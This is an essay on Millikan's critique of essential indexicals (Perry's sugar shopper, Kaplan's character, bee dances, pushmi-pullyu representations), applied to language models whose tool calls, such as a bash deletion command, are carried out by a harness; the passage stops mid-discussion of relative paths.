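# Millikan's account of indexicality and language models that act through a harness

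## Why action seemed to need the thought "I", and how a language model acts

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose referent changes with the context. Many philosophers hold that thought, like speech, contains indexicals, and that nobody can act on what they know without them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan rejects both claims. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (Millikan 2021, revised from a 1990 paper) holds that a thought about oneself moves one to act because of its function, and that its meaning contains nothing indexical. Language models are a new kind of case for this dispute. A language model is a program that produces text, and it acts on files, websites or machines only because a second program, the harness, reads the text and carries out the actions it specifies.

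### The shopper and the sugar

The dispute grew out of a story that the philosopher John Perry told about himself in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He followed a trail of sugar along a supermarket floor, up one side of a tall counter and back down the other, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. Then he realized that he was the shopper, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his own cart.

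Perry's beliefs changed, and the change explains why he stopped. The new belief is hard to specify. Perry would report it as "I am making a mess". Suppose he replaces that "I" with his name and says, "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess." This explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and that belief again contains "I". Perry notes that "I came to believe that de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it just as well, provided he also believed that he was de Gaulle. The explanation therefore depends on a belief of the form "I am so-and-so", whichever name is used.

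A description can't replace "I" either. Perry might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but then he needs the further belief that he is that philosopher. The description might also be wrong, because he might have forgotten that he shaved and that he went to the A & P instead of the Safeway. His belief about the bearded philosopher in the Safeway would then be false, but his belief that he is making a mess would still be true, so they can't be the same belief.

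In one version, Perry even points at himself without realizing it. He sees a man in the mirrors at either end of the counter and takes him for the messy shopper. He says "He is making a mess", which is true because the man is Perry himself, but he pushes his cart faster to catch up with him.

Perry calls the "I" in "I am making a mess" an essential indexical, because without it the explanation of what he did fails or needs an assumption that brings the "I" back in. The same is true of "now". A professor has known all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and then he gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

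### Content, character and the bear

The usual vocabulary for what changed in the supermarket comes from David Kaplan, whose work Perry had read in draft. Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, separates two kinds of meaning. Content is what a person says by using a sentence on a given occasion. If Kaplan says "I was insulted yesterday" today and you say the same words tomorrow, the two of you have said different things, about different people and different days. (An order has content too: what it directs someone to do.) Character is the rule that leads from the context of use to the content. For "I", the rule is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Kaplan represents both as functions:

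- character: contexts → contents
- content: circumstances → extensions

A circumstance is a possible state of the world, usually at a particular time. A sentence's extension is its truth or falsity, and a name's extension is the thing it names.

In a context with speaker *a* and time *t*, the character of "I am making a mess" gives the content that *a* is making a mess at *t*. In the supermarket case, this content is true if the speaker is Perry and false if the speaker is the shopper in the next aisle. The character of "John Perry is making a mess" gives a content about Perry no matter who is speaking. So when Perry utters both sentences at the same moment, they have the same content but different characters. In these terms, an indexical is an expression whose character gives different contents in different contexts.

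Kaplan links character to the mind because of a thought experiment about twins. Castor and Pollux grow up under identical conditions, and experimenters correct their brains whenever the two begin to differ. Each sincerely says, "My brother was born before I was." They are in the same psychological state, yet one has a true belief and the other a false one. So what they share can be character but not content.

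The claim that character also drives behaviour rests on an example about a bear from Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), published two years before his sugar example. You and Perry each think, "A bear is about to attack me," and you both roll up in a ball and keep still. The contents of the two thoughts differ, since one is about you and the other is about Perry, but the behaviour is the same. Now suppose you both believe that the bear is about to attack Perry. He rolls up in a ball and you run for help, so the behaviour differs although the content is the same. It seems that to predict what a person will do, one needs to know how the person is thinking of the fact, not only the fact itself.

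Perry's 1977 text uses the word "sense" where later readers expect "character". Kaplan substituted his own term when he quoted the passage, and said so. Millikan calls this reworded version ubiquitous. Kaplan also added a case in which a man sees, reflected in a window, somebody whose trousers seem to be on fire. What the man does next depends on whether he thinks "his pants are on fire" or "my pants are on fire". These examples, none of which comes from an experiment, persuade because nearly everyone agrees about what the people in them would do.

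The kind of belief Perry lacked while he was circling the counter is called *de se*, a term from David Lewis. A *de se* belief is a belief about oneself that one holds as being about oneself and would normally express with "I". In front of the mirrors, Perry has a belief about himself that is not *de se*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, even though there is no further fact about the world for him to learn. Perry gives a similar example in which Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a full biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library without finding out who or where he is.

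Perry rejects one possible repair to the theory of belief, which is to let people believe propositions that are true for some people and false for others. "I am making a mess" would be true for Perry and false for the next shopper. But the other shopper can also believe that this proposition is true for Perry, and that gives her no reason to look in her cart. Requiring the believer to be the person for whom the proposition is true doesn't help either. The professor could have written "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard hours ago, believing that it would be true for him at noon. When noon arrives, he still believes this, but he may stay seated if he has lost track of the time.

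Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All the well-meaning shoppers who have been ready to say "I am making a mess" were in the same state, and that state led each of them to look in their own cart. But each believed something different, because each belief was about a different shopper. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, and anyone can be in the state that goes with the sentence "I am making a mess", but only Perry can hold that belief by being in that state.

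### The orthodox conclusion

Cases like these led to the general doctrine that an agent can act on its knowledge of the world only if it can think indexical thoughts. Before attacking this doctrine, Millikan illustrates it with a traveller to Boston. Knowing that the 8:25 train goes there may help the traveller, but the knowledge is useless until the traveller can look at a particular train and think, "*that* is the 8:25."

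The reasoning behind the doctrine is roughly that an agent can know any number of facts about itself under names and descriptions, but to act on one of them it has to recognise that the person concerned is "me". Learning more facts under more names doesn't help, as Lingens found, because the agent still has to recognise that each new name is its own. On this view, only an "I" thought provides that recognition, and "I" thoughts are indexical. Some writers went on to treat indexicality as the mark of having a point of view at all. Colin McGinn, whom Millikan quotes, held that all the essential indexicals are linked with "I", so that to think of a thing as "here" or "that" is to think of it in relation to oneself.

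This goes further than Perry did in 1979. He concluded that people's belief states, not the propositions they believe, are crucial for explaining action, and that we use sentences containing indexicals to pick out those states. Saying that the states themselves contain an indexical is a further step, and saying that no agent of any kind can act without one is another.

Philosophers dispute the doctrine. In a 2013 book, Cappelen and Dever deny that indexicality plays any distinctive role in explaining action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* presents their case alongside Millikan's, with the replies to both. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally meant.

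### What a language model puts out, and what a harness does with it

When Perry realises that he is making a mess, he reaches for the sack with his own hands. A language model, by contrast, can only output text. Software first converts the input text into tokens, whole numbers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model produces a further sequence of tokens from these, and software converts them back into text. According to a glossary on the developer platform Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a model on its own also has no memory between calls and no loop, so it stops after answering one prompt.

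The output may include a tool call, which is structured text that names an action and its arguments. A tool call by itself changes nothing in the world. As Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of agent systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, "A proposal is not an executed action". Something else has to check the call, run it and observe the result.

That something is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering article from the company that makes the Claude models, gives "agent harness" and "scaffold" as two names for the software that lets a model work as an agent. This software takes in the inputs, manages the tool calls and hands back the results. Guo and colleagues write an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, a model M and a harness H, and they divide the harness into six parts:

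- an interface that turns events in the environment into something the model can take as input
- a manager for what goes into each input
- a control loop
- an interface that maps outputs onto operations a computer can run
- a store for the history and for any files the work produces
- a layer of checks and permissions

Engineers don't yet use the word "harness" consistently. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and parsing rules, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Hugging Face also records a broader use, in which the harness is everything in an agent except the model. This use suits the philosophical question better, because that question concerns everything that happens to the model's output. *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (2026), a position paper, doesn't count a web page that merely forwards a user's text to a model as a harness, because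 such a page doesn't mediate any action or shape what happens over time.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the basic loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. Suppose the user types a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

1. The harness builds the input. It puts together general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent has permission to do, a short message giving the current working directory and the user's command shell, and finally the request.
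2. It calls the model with this input.
3. It reads the output, which contains either a tool call or a message for the user.
4. If there is a tool call, it runs it. In Bolin's example the first call is a shell command that prints the README file, and the harness executes the command on the user's machine.
5. It appends the call and the result (here, the text of the README) to the end of the earlier input.
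6. It calls the model again with the longer input. The cycle repeats until the output is a message to the user with no tool call in it. Then the harness stops and control returns to the user.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message, which is often the least important product. It might be only a note that a diagram is now in place. The work itself is in the files that the harness changed.

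Two features of this arrangement matter for the philosophy. The first is that little carries over from one call to the next. Codex keeps requests stateless, so it resends the whole history with each one. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows quadratically with the length of the conversation. When the history gets too long for the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can involve, the harness replaces it with a shorter stand-in. If the model's fifth output takes account of what happened after the second, that is because the harness put a record of it into the fifth input.

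The harness also controls whether a model's output has an effect. A command the model writes is only text until the harness runs it, and the harness can instead refuse it or hold it until the user approves. Codex restricts its shell tool to certain folders, and the model's input includes instructions about when to ask the user for permission.

On the orthodox view, an agent of this kind should need some counterpart of the shopper's "I" to act on what its input contains, and one would look for that counterpart in the model. On Millikan's view, a self-directed thought is special because of how it is used, not because its meaning contains an indexical. This suggests looking instead at where the model's output is used, which in these systems is mostly outside the model, in a program that other people may have written. This is an application of her view, not a claim she makes. Her paper's examples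 are people, honey bees and beavers, and it does not discuss language models. In people, the thought and the abilities it sets off belong to one organism with one history, and it isn't obvious that her account still applies when they are separated. The question is whether a harness can supply the use that, on her account, makes self-directed thought special.

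## The bee dance and the unsigned postcard in Millikan's account

Millikan claims that a self-directed thought gets its power from its function. This claim rests on a theory of representation that she developed before she wrote about indexicals. She presented the theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and more briefly in the essay "Biosemantics" (1989). It covers anything that represents something else, including beliefs, English sentences and the dances of honey bees, and its basic notion comes from biology.

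### Functions with a history

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping explains why animals go on growing hearts, so pumping is the heart's proper function. A type's proper function is whatever past things of that type did that explains why the type keeps being reproduced. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) describes two ways a thing can have such a function. It may be a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and exist because they performed it. Or a device with its own function may have made the thing as its normal means of performing that function. Millikan calls the second kind of function "derived".

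Derived functions let the theory cover things that have never existed before. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, a 1995 reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, Millikan describes identical twins, one of whom plays the violin and the other the clarinet. The violinist has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, and the clarinettist has one on the side of the right thumb. The twins have the same genes, and humans did not evolve to play the clarinet, but each callus has the function of protecting the skin beneath it. A belief that nobody has held before, such as Millikan's example that persimmons cure mumps, can also have a function, because it comes from belief-forming mechanisms that have one.

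A thing can have a proper function that it can't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the case of a damaged pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if the damage makes that impossible. A thing can also have a function that others of its type rarely perform. The eyeblink reflex keeps dirt out of the eye only once in many blinks, but those few successes account for its survival. Millikan relies on this difference between having a function and performing it to explain how a representation, such as a belief, can be false and still be a representation.

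The theory also needs to explain how things perform their functions when they succeed. A Normal explanation (Millikan capitalizes the N) describes how things of a type performed their function in most of the past cases that helped the type survive. Normal conditions are the circumstances that such an explanation has to mention. For a heart, they include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, points out that Normal conditions can be very rare. For a sperm, they include the presence of an ovum, which most sperm never meet.

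### What makes a dance mean nectar

On Millikan's theory, a representation always stands between two systems, a producer that makes it and a consumer that uses it to do something. When a honey bee returns from a good patch of flowers and dances in the hive, the producer is the mechanism in the dancer that shapes the dance. The consumers are the mechanisms in the watching bees that turn the dance into a flight. A producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as they are with beliefs. Either way, natural selection must have fitted them to each other, so that each can do its job in the Normal way only if the other does too.

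The dance varies in two respects that matter, which Echeverri, in *Putting I-Thoughts to Work*, summarises from Millikan's 1984 book. The angle of the dance to the vertical corresponds to the direction of the nectar, which the bees take relative to the sun, and the duration of the dance corresponds to its distance from the hive. As a rule:

- (angle θ, duration *d*) → nectar at angle θ from the sun and at distance *f*(*d*) from the hive

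To find out what a dance represents, Millikan asks how past dances led bees to nectar. In nearly all the cases that helped the bees survive, the rule that maps dances to places picked out a place with nectar, and the watching bees found the nectar because they flew there. Nectar at that place is therefore a Normal condition for the success of the watching bees, who are the dance's consumers, and it is the content of the dance.

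Bees can also find nectar by luck. Millikan imagines that there is no nectar at the spot, but that the bees pass some on the way, or that a strong east wind blows them onto a patch to the west of it. In another case, the owner of a bee trap is waiting at the spot and carries them off to a good site. These accidents don't change what the dance means, even if some of the bees' ancestors found nectar through similar ones, because no single explanation of that kind covers the history of the dance.

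Many Normal conditions are not part of the content either. The weather has to be mild, the air clean and the route free of bee-eaters. The dance doesn't represent any of these things, because dancers cannot vary the dance with the weather and watchers could not use such a variation. Millikan requires a representation to belong to a system in which changes in the sign correspond to changes in the world and consumers use that correspondence.

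Unlike many other philosophers, Millikan starts from how a sign is used instead of what causes it. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, goes over her best-known example, a bacterium with tiny internal magnets called magnetosomes. The magnets line up with magnetic north, which steers the bacterium away from oxygen-rich water that would poison it. The parts of the bacterium that respond to the magnets' pull need it to lead away from oxygen, so on Millikan's theory the pull represents the direction away from oxygen. If content came from causes, the pull would represent north, which is of no use to the bacterium. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes, respectively, because those are the dangers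 that the responses suit.

The producer also matters. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan says that a representation has content only if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to match signs to the world by the rule the consumers depend on. The mechanism must also have had some effective way of doing this. So something doesn't become a representation just because a consumer reacts to it in a useful way.

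### The hen's call and the shopping list

So far the content of a dance is a fact about nectar. But the dance also sends bees somewhere, and Millikan takes this to be a second kind of content. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with a grocery list, an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. When you shop from the list, it is directive, and if your bag doesn't match it, you have the wrong things in your bag. When you use the same list as an inventory of what you have bought, it is descriptive, and any mismatch is a mistake in the list.

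A representation is directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents. Desires are directive, even though most are never fulfilled. A representation is descriptive if its users can perform their own functions in the Normal way only when what it represents is the case. Millikan's example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief may help her keep dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella, but either way, she can succeed only by luck unless there is an umbrella in the closet.

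When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so it has directive content, roughly "come here now and eat". The chicks get fed only if there is food where the hen is calling, so the call also has descriptive content, roughly "here's food now". Millikan calls a representation with both kinds of content a pushmi-pullyu, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

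A pushmi-pullyu is simpler than a description added to a directive. A creature that stores plain facts also needs goals and some ability to infer what to do from the two together. Millikan assumes that a chick doesn't need to combine a belief that there is food over there with a desire to eat and conclude that it should go. The hen's call triggers running without this reasoning, and where the chick runs depends on where the hen has found food. The bee dance works the same way. Some evidence suggests that a watching bee first marks the nectar's location on an inner map of its surroundings, but if the bee only ever uses such marks to fly to the flowers, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu too.

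Artiga objects that this category would include every representation. By the theory's own definitions, every representation has a consumer, and every consumer has the function of producing some effect. If having such an effect is enough to make a representation directive, then all representations are directive, including the belief about the umbrella. Millikan can reply that, as she words it, a directive must guide its users towards the very thing it represents. The belief about the umbrella may lead to a walk to the closet or to a conclusion about Susan, but it doesn't have the function of putting an umbrella in the closet. This reply works better for beliefs than for animal signals, because the hen's call has the function of moving the chicks, not of producing the food it describes. Both sides count intentions as directive and disagree about how far the category extends.

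Human intentions matter most for the argument about indexicals. Millikan suggests that they are pushmi-pullyus, because an intention to go to the bank both guides a person there and records where they are going to be, which helps them plan the rest of the day. A brain that already holds the directive would waste space by storing a separate prediction. An intention describes the person as going to do the same thing it directs them to do, whereas the hen's call describes one thing and directs another. Millikan offers this as a hypothesis about the brain and supports it by appeal to economy, not experiment.

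### Two postcards

Millikan attacks the doctrine that indexical thoughts connect an agent's knowledge to its actions. Her first argument against it concerns how an indexical gets its referent. Each indexical has what she calls an indexical adapting relation, the relation that something must bear to a particular occurrence of the word to be its referent. The referent of "I" is whoever produced that occurrence, the referent of "you" is the person addressed, and the referent of "here" is a place near where the word was uttered.

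Suppose you receive an undated postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, saying that he is leaving for a few days in Rome. You know how Alvin is related to the word "I" on the card, because he wrote it, and how you are related to that word, because you are holding the card. But you can't work out from these two relations where Alvin is now or how to reach him. Millikan says they have no "vector sum". If indexicals served to orient people for action, the two relations should add up to a relation between you and Alvin that you could act on.

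Moving the indexical into the reader's head doesn't help. Suppose your thoughts of the novelist Iris Murdoch were indexicals that referred to whoever originally caused them. Your head would then contain a sign with a known relation to Murdoch, but you still wouldn't know how to find her. Some indexicals, such as "that colour", refer to kinds, and it is hard to see what it would mean to act towards a colour from a certain position.

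Most of the relations that matter for action are not ones through which an indexical gets its referent. To lift a crate, a person has to take account of its weight relative to their own strength, and to jump a ditch, its width relative to how far they can jump. Some actions also don't depend on perceiving where things are. Millikan imagines that she is in a jail cell and a kindly guard tells her that the trigger for the door is under her left index finger. To get out, she needs to know how to press down with that finger, but she doesn't need to perceive anything.

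Even so, the first postcard shows only that indexicals in general don't orient anyone. The thought "I", if it is an indexical, is an unusually favourable case, because the same person produces and interprets it. Here the two relations together mean that the person the thought is about is the person about to act, and few relations matter more to action than that one. Millikan allows that an indexical's adapting relation might be relevant to action in some cases, but replies that the indexical still wouldn't convey the relation, because its interpreter has to know about it already.

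Millikan illustrates this with a second postcard, an example of Perry's that she says she is turning on its side. A card arrives that reads "I am having a good time now," but its postmark, return address and signature are illegible. Perry held that the message's truth conditions are that whoever wrote the card was having a good time when they wrote it. For Millikan, this is only what a reader knows from knowing English. The writer meant to pass on something about a particular person at a particular time, and the reader receives none of it. A reader might infer that somebody somewhere was enjoying themselves, but this would be like inferring from footprints that somebody had walked by.

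Millikan thinks Perry has confused knowing how to find out what a sentence means with knowing how to find out whether it is true. On his principle, she says, "John has brown hair" would have the truth condition that whichever John the speaker had in mind has brown hair. The reader of an indexical always needs some other way of identifying its referent, which is why Alvin had to sign his card. A pointing finger is no help to someone who can't see what it points at, and neither is a shout of "here" in the dark to someone who is deaf in one ear and can't tell where sounds come from.

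### Why nobody has to look up their own "I"

Millikan then asks whether a thinker ever interprets her own thoughts in this way, which first requires an account of what interpreting a thought would be. She argues that a thinker identifies what a thought refers to by combining it with other thoughts about the same thing. For example, if you believe that Alvin has the keys and that Alvin is in Rome, and you take both beliefs to be about the same man, you can conclude that the keys are in Rome. Grasping what a thought refers to is largely the ability to make such connections correctly.

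To connect indexical speech with what you already know, you have to use the context. When Alvin says "I am tired", you can add this to what you know about Alvin only after finding out, independently of the word "I", who spoke. If thought contained an indexical "I", the thinker would likewise have to establish whose "I" it was each time before she could combine the thought with others about herself.

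Millikan writes "@RM" for the inner term she uses to think of herself in the way that leads to action. She connects one thought containing "@RM" with another simply because the same term occurs in both, as she would with any name she knew. The term's referent couldn't shift anyway, because every occurrence of "@RM" that she will ever have to deal with is in her own head and refers to her.

The philosopher Michael Devitt held that the reference of "I" in thought depends on the head it is in, which would make the head the relevant context for a mental indexical. Millikan asks for whom "I" would then be an indexical. If all people thought in one inner language with a common self-name, God or a brain-reading machine would have to check whose head each occurrence was in, but the thinkers, whose language it is, would not. She compares the brain reader to someone who looks at a chameleon's back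 to find out what it has been sitting on. The colour is informative to the observer, but the chameleon does not use it as a description.

This argument depends on how "indexical" is defined. For Millikan, a sign is indexical only if an interpreter has to use its context to find its referent. Kaplan's definition requires only that the referent depend on the context according to a rule, whether or not anyone consults the rule. A self-name common to all thinkers would meet Kaplan's condition but not Millikan's, and Echeverri uses this difference to argue that the concept of oneself is indexical after all.

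Millikan still has to explain why saying "I" reveals something that saying one's own name doesn't. If she had amnesia, she could say "Ruth Millikan was born in Philadelphia" without realising that she was Ruth Millikan. If she said "I was born in Philadelphia", she would show that she took this to be true of herself. Her explanation concerns speaking rather than thinking. A speaker produces words with the body she controls, so if she understands English, she knows that any "I" she says on purpose will refer to whoever controls that body.

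### Three claims, and a correction

Readers often take Millikan's position as a single thesis, but it contains three claims:

- (a) There are no mental indexicals.
- (b) A thinker represents herself by an active self-name, which differs from other names only in its tie to her abilities to act.
- (c) Most intentions don't represent the thinker at all, because they guide nobody's actions but hers.

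Claims (a) and (b) are central to the 1990 essay. Echeverri quotes the original wording, in which Millikan says that her "inner name" for herself is connected with her know-how, meaning her abilities and dispositions to act. It names someone she knows how to manipulate directly. In other respects it is a Millian name (after John Stuart Mill), a name whose meaning is just the thing it names. So the thoughts "@RM is in danger" and "Ruth Millikan is in danger" have the same subject, but only the first is sure to make her run.

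Millikan introduced claim (c) in a revised version of the essay. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists the revision under a new title, "The Myth of Mental Indexicals", in the collection *Self-Reference and Self-Awareness* (2001), which also contains Perry's paper about the sugar. The copy on her university's website, which dates from 2021, keeps the old title. In a note at the start, Millikan says that most of the new material is towards the end, where claim (c) appears. The passage also relies on pushmi-pullyu representations, the subject of her 1995 paper.

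In the revision, Millikan changes (b) in two steps. She first asks what could make a name "active", and suggests that the active name is the name for oneself that occurs in one's intentions, which are pushmi-pullyus. She then says that this is still not quite right, because she suspects that intentions don't usually contain such a name. She also makes related changes earlier in the text, where she replaces the 1990 essay's "inner name" with the vaguer "inner way of representing" and warns that treating "@RM" as a name is probably a mistake.

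She also strengthened (a). In 1990 she had allowed one case of indexicality in the mind, which was perception. A percept seemed to refer to whatever caused it, and the perceiver kept hold of the referent by following it with the eyes or the feet. The revision withdraws this in a note. Someone who sees Aunt Alice in the distance and takes her for Aunt Nellie has a percept caused by Alice, but its object, in the sense in which a belief has an object, is Nellie. So the cause of a percept doesn't settle what it is about, and the last of the mental indexicals disappears. (Her treatment of "now", on which the time of a thought itself represents a time, also belongs to the attempt to remove them all.)

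Keeping the claims apart matters because a philosopher can accept one and reject another. Perry believes in essential indexicals, so he denies (a), but he holds something very close to (c). In a passage that Echeverri quotes, Perry describes someone who sees a glass of water and drinks from it. The person needs no notion of themselves, because the connection between their eyes and arms guarantees that the one who sees the glass is the one who reaches for it. Conversely, someone might accept (a) and (b) without (c), holding that the mind contains no indexicals but that every intention includes a name for the person who has it.

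The evidence for (c) is modest. Millikan mentions that people talking to themselves often leave themselves out, as in "And now to bed", and that orders such as "Close the door, please" don't mention the person who must obey them. Her example from perception is better. She can walk towards the church at the end of the square without seeing her own legs, although she sees how far away the church is from her. But the main support for (c) is the comparison with bees.

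### The hive and the sun

If a bee dances at 60 degrees to the vertical instead of 40, the dance represents nectar in another direction. If the dance lasts three seconds instead of two, it represents nectar farther away. The rule for the dance has only these two variables, so a bee can't give the direction of nectar from an oak tree or the moon instead of the hive, and it can't use the dance to signal danger instead of nectar. But in the English sentence "There is nectar 500 metres from the hive", a speaker can replace "hive" with "oak" or "nectar" with "danger", and each replacement gives a new sentence about something else.

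The dance represents nectar at a certain distance and in a certain direction from this hive. The hive, the sun and the nectar are unarticulated elements of its content, meaning that no part of the dance stands for any of them. The watching bees don't need the dance to specify a hive, because they always set out from the same one.

No part of the dance stands for the hive or the weather. The bees need both the hive and good weather to succeed, but only the hive has a place in the rule that connects dances with the world. The dance varies with the direction of the nectar from the hive, but not with the weather. So the hive is a fixed term of the relation that the dance represents, whereas good weather is only a condition for success. Millikan doesn't spell out this distinction, but without it her remarks about the dance would conflict with her principle that nothing represents a condition with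 which it doesn't vary.

The place of the dance does seem to vary with the hive, and a dance in a neighbouring hive would be about nectar near that hive. Millikan says that when a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others, the place of the splash represents the place of the danger. The likeliest reason the place of the dance doesn't represent the hive in the same way is that the dance's consumers, unlike the beavers, don't have to respond differently to signals in different places. A worker bee follows dances in its own hive and never has to allow for dances in another. On this explanation, an element can remain unarticulated for exactly as long as the consumers don't have to cope with variation in it.

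Millikan makes the same argument about intentions. Her intentions have the function of guiding only her own actions, so she never has to allow for differences in who has the intention or who is supposed to act on it. Her intention to close the door needs a part for the closing, because she could have intended to open it, and a part for the door, because she could have intended to close a window, but it doesn't need a part for her. Vision similarly shows where things are relative to her, and nothing in the percept could be changed to show where they are relative to some other place. She can imagine how the square looks from the church tower, but she has to climb the tower to see it from there.

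Claim (c) covers what people do routinely, but it doesn't show that every thought can do without a self-name. It doesn't obviously apply to Perry's trouble in the supermarket. He had information about "the shopper with the torn sack", and something had to connect that description with the person whose hands could fix the sack. The revised essay doesn't specify exactly which thoughts still need "@RM".

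### Does the force lie in use or in content?

For claim (b), it is fair to sum up Millikan as saying that a self-directed thought's power to move the thinker lies in its use and not in its content. "@RM" and "Ruth Millikan" name the same woman, so whom the two thoughts are about can't explain why they lead her to do different things. The difference comes from the connection between "@RM" and her abilities.

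A summary of Millikan's whole theory is misleading if it treats use and content as independent of each other. On her view, what a representation is about depends on what its consumers need from it or on what it has the function of getting them to do. She writes in her 1995 paper that "there is no such thing as content without mood or attitude", so nothing has content before it has the job of describing or directing.

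Millikan's intention to close the door, for example, has the function of guiding her own movements until she has closed it. If a draught slams the door first, the door is shut but the intention hasn't performed its function. The intention therefore directs that *she* close the door, so she is part of its content, although no part of the intention stands for her. She is part of that content because of how she uses the intention, since the same inner sign in another person's head would have directed that person.

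Millikan's phrasing of (c) is not quite consistent. When she introduces it, she suspects that the self is usually not represented at all. A few lines later she writes that intentions needn't represent her "explicitly", and she speaks of an inarticulateness in how they represent the self. The second wording fits her account of the dance better, since the hive is certainly part of what the bees learn. Claim (c) is then best read as saying that intentions have no *part* that represents the thinker. A more accurate summary of the theory would be that the function of a self-directed thought explains both why it moves the thinker and whom it concerns, and that an indexical would add nothing to either explanation.

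This reading brings in ideas that the essay on indexicals doesn't use to state its thesis. In both the 1990 version and the revision, Millikan says that what distinguishes these thoughts is "their function, their psychological role". "Psychological role" might mean only what a thought is disposed to cause. Philosophers who define mental states by their roles often mean that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry contrasts such causal roles with functions that come from a history of selection. Millikan indicates which she means in a note, where she says that abilities express biological purposes and are very different from mere causal dispositions. Treating the systems that act on a self-directed thought as its consumers, in the sense of "Biosemantics", is still an interpretation, though Millikan invites it by bringing the bees into the revised essay.

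The causal and consumer readings give different results when a thought's present effects don't match the function its history gave it. If a stroke cuts the connection between someone's intentions and their limbs, the intentions lose their causal role but keep their proper function, and they are still intentions that this person move. If a freak accident wired one person's brain to another's arm, the first person's thoughts would have a causal role in moving the arm immediately, but no history would have made this their function. In healthy people the readings almost always agree, because the systems that form intentions evolved together with the systems that carry them out. A harness can carry out a model's output the first time anyone runs it. On the causal reading, that would be enough for the output to have the role Millikan describes, but on the consumer reading we also have to ask what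 the harness is for and how it came to have that function.

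## A tool call that never says who acts

According to claim (c), an intention usually has no part that stands for the thinker. This is easier to test on a tool call, which is all text, than on a person's intention, which nobody can inspect directly. Suppose a coding agent is tidying the code of a web shop, and the model outputs a call to a tool named "bash" with the command `rm -r ./build`. Bash is a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and this command deletes the folder "build" and everything in it.

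### What the call contains and what the harness adds

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the company's current documentation for such calls, sets out the format. The call has four fields: a label that marks it as a tool call, an identifier for matching the result to the call, the name of the tool, and the input. For the deletion, the input is:

`{"command": "rm -r ./build"}`

The input can have only one other field, "restart", which makes the harness kill the shell and start a new one. Developers can't add fields, because Anthropic built the format into the model. So there is no field for a person, a program, an account or a machine. The reply containing the call is labeled "assistant", like every other reply from the model, but that label identifies who wrote the reply, not who will carry out the command.

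According to the documentation for developers, "Your application owns everything else." Anthropic's sample harness starts one long-lived bash process and feeds each command into it. The process runs on a particular machine, under a particular user account and in a particular working directory, the folder from which the shell reads any path that doesn't start at the top of the file system. The harness also determines when the command runs. Anthropic's sample safety check would refuse this command because "rm" is not among the nine commands it allows, which include "ls" and "cat".

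| Element of the deletion | What supplies it | What the model could write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | the call ("bash") | the name of another available tool |
| Action | the call (`rm -r`) | `ls` to list the folder, `mv` to move it |
| Target | the call (`./build`) | `./dist`, or a full path |
| Working directory | the shell session | a full path, which makes it irrelevant |
| Account and machine | the shell session | a longer command that switches to others |
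| Moment | the harness | a longer command that waits first |
| Executor of the call | the harness | nothing |

Millikan tested the bee dance by asking which aspects of it a bee could vary to represent something else. In the tool call, replacing "build" with "dist" changes which folder is to be deleted, and replacing `rm -r` with `ls` directs a listing instead of a deletion. No replacement changes which agent is to do the deleting. The executor is missing from the call, just as the hive is missing from the dance, so claim (c) seems to fit.

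Bash is a much richer language than the dance, which complicates the comparison. The command `sudo -u deploy rm -r ./build` does the deletion under an account named "deploy", and `ssh` can run it on another machine. So the account and the machine are not quite like the hive, because the model could have specified them. But something still has to run `sudo` or `ssh`, and however long the command becomes, it has no part for the system that receives the call and starts to carry it out. "Have Tom close the door" likewise mentions Tom but not the person who must go and speak to him.

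### A path that depends on where the shell is

The target raises a different problem, because the dot in `./build` stands for the working directory, which can change. In Anthropic's example, one command moves the session into `/tmp` and the next command still runs there. The same command therefore deletes the shop's build folder if the session is in `/home/dev/shop`, but the blog's build folder if an earlier command moved the session to `/home/dev/blog`.

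The relative path is indexical by Millikan's criterion, because its interpreter has to use the context to find the folder. The call doesn't include the working directory, so the operating system looks it up in the record it keeps for each running process.

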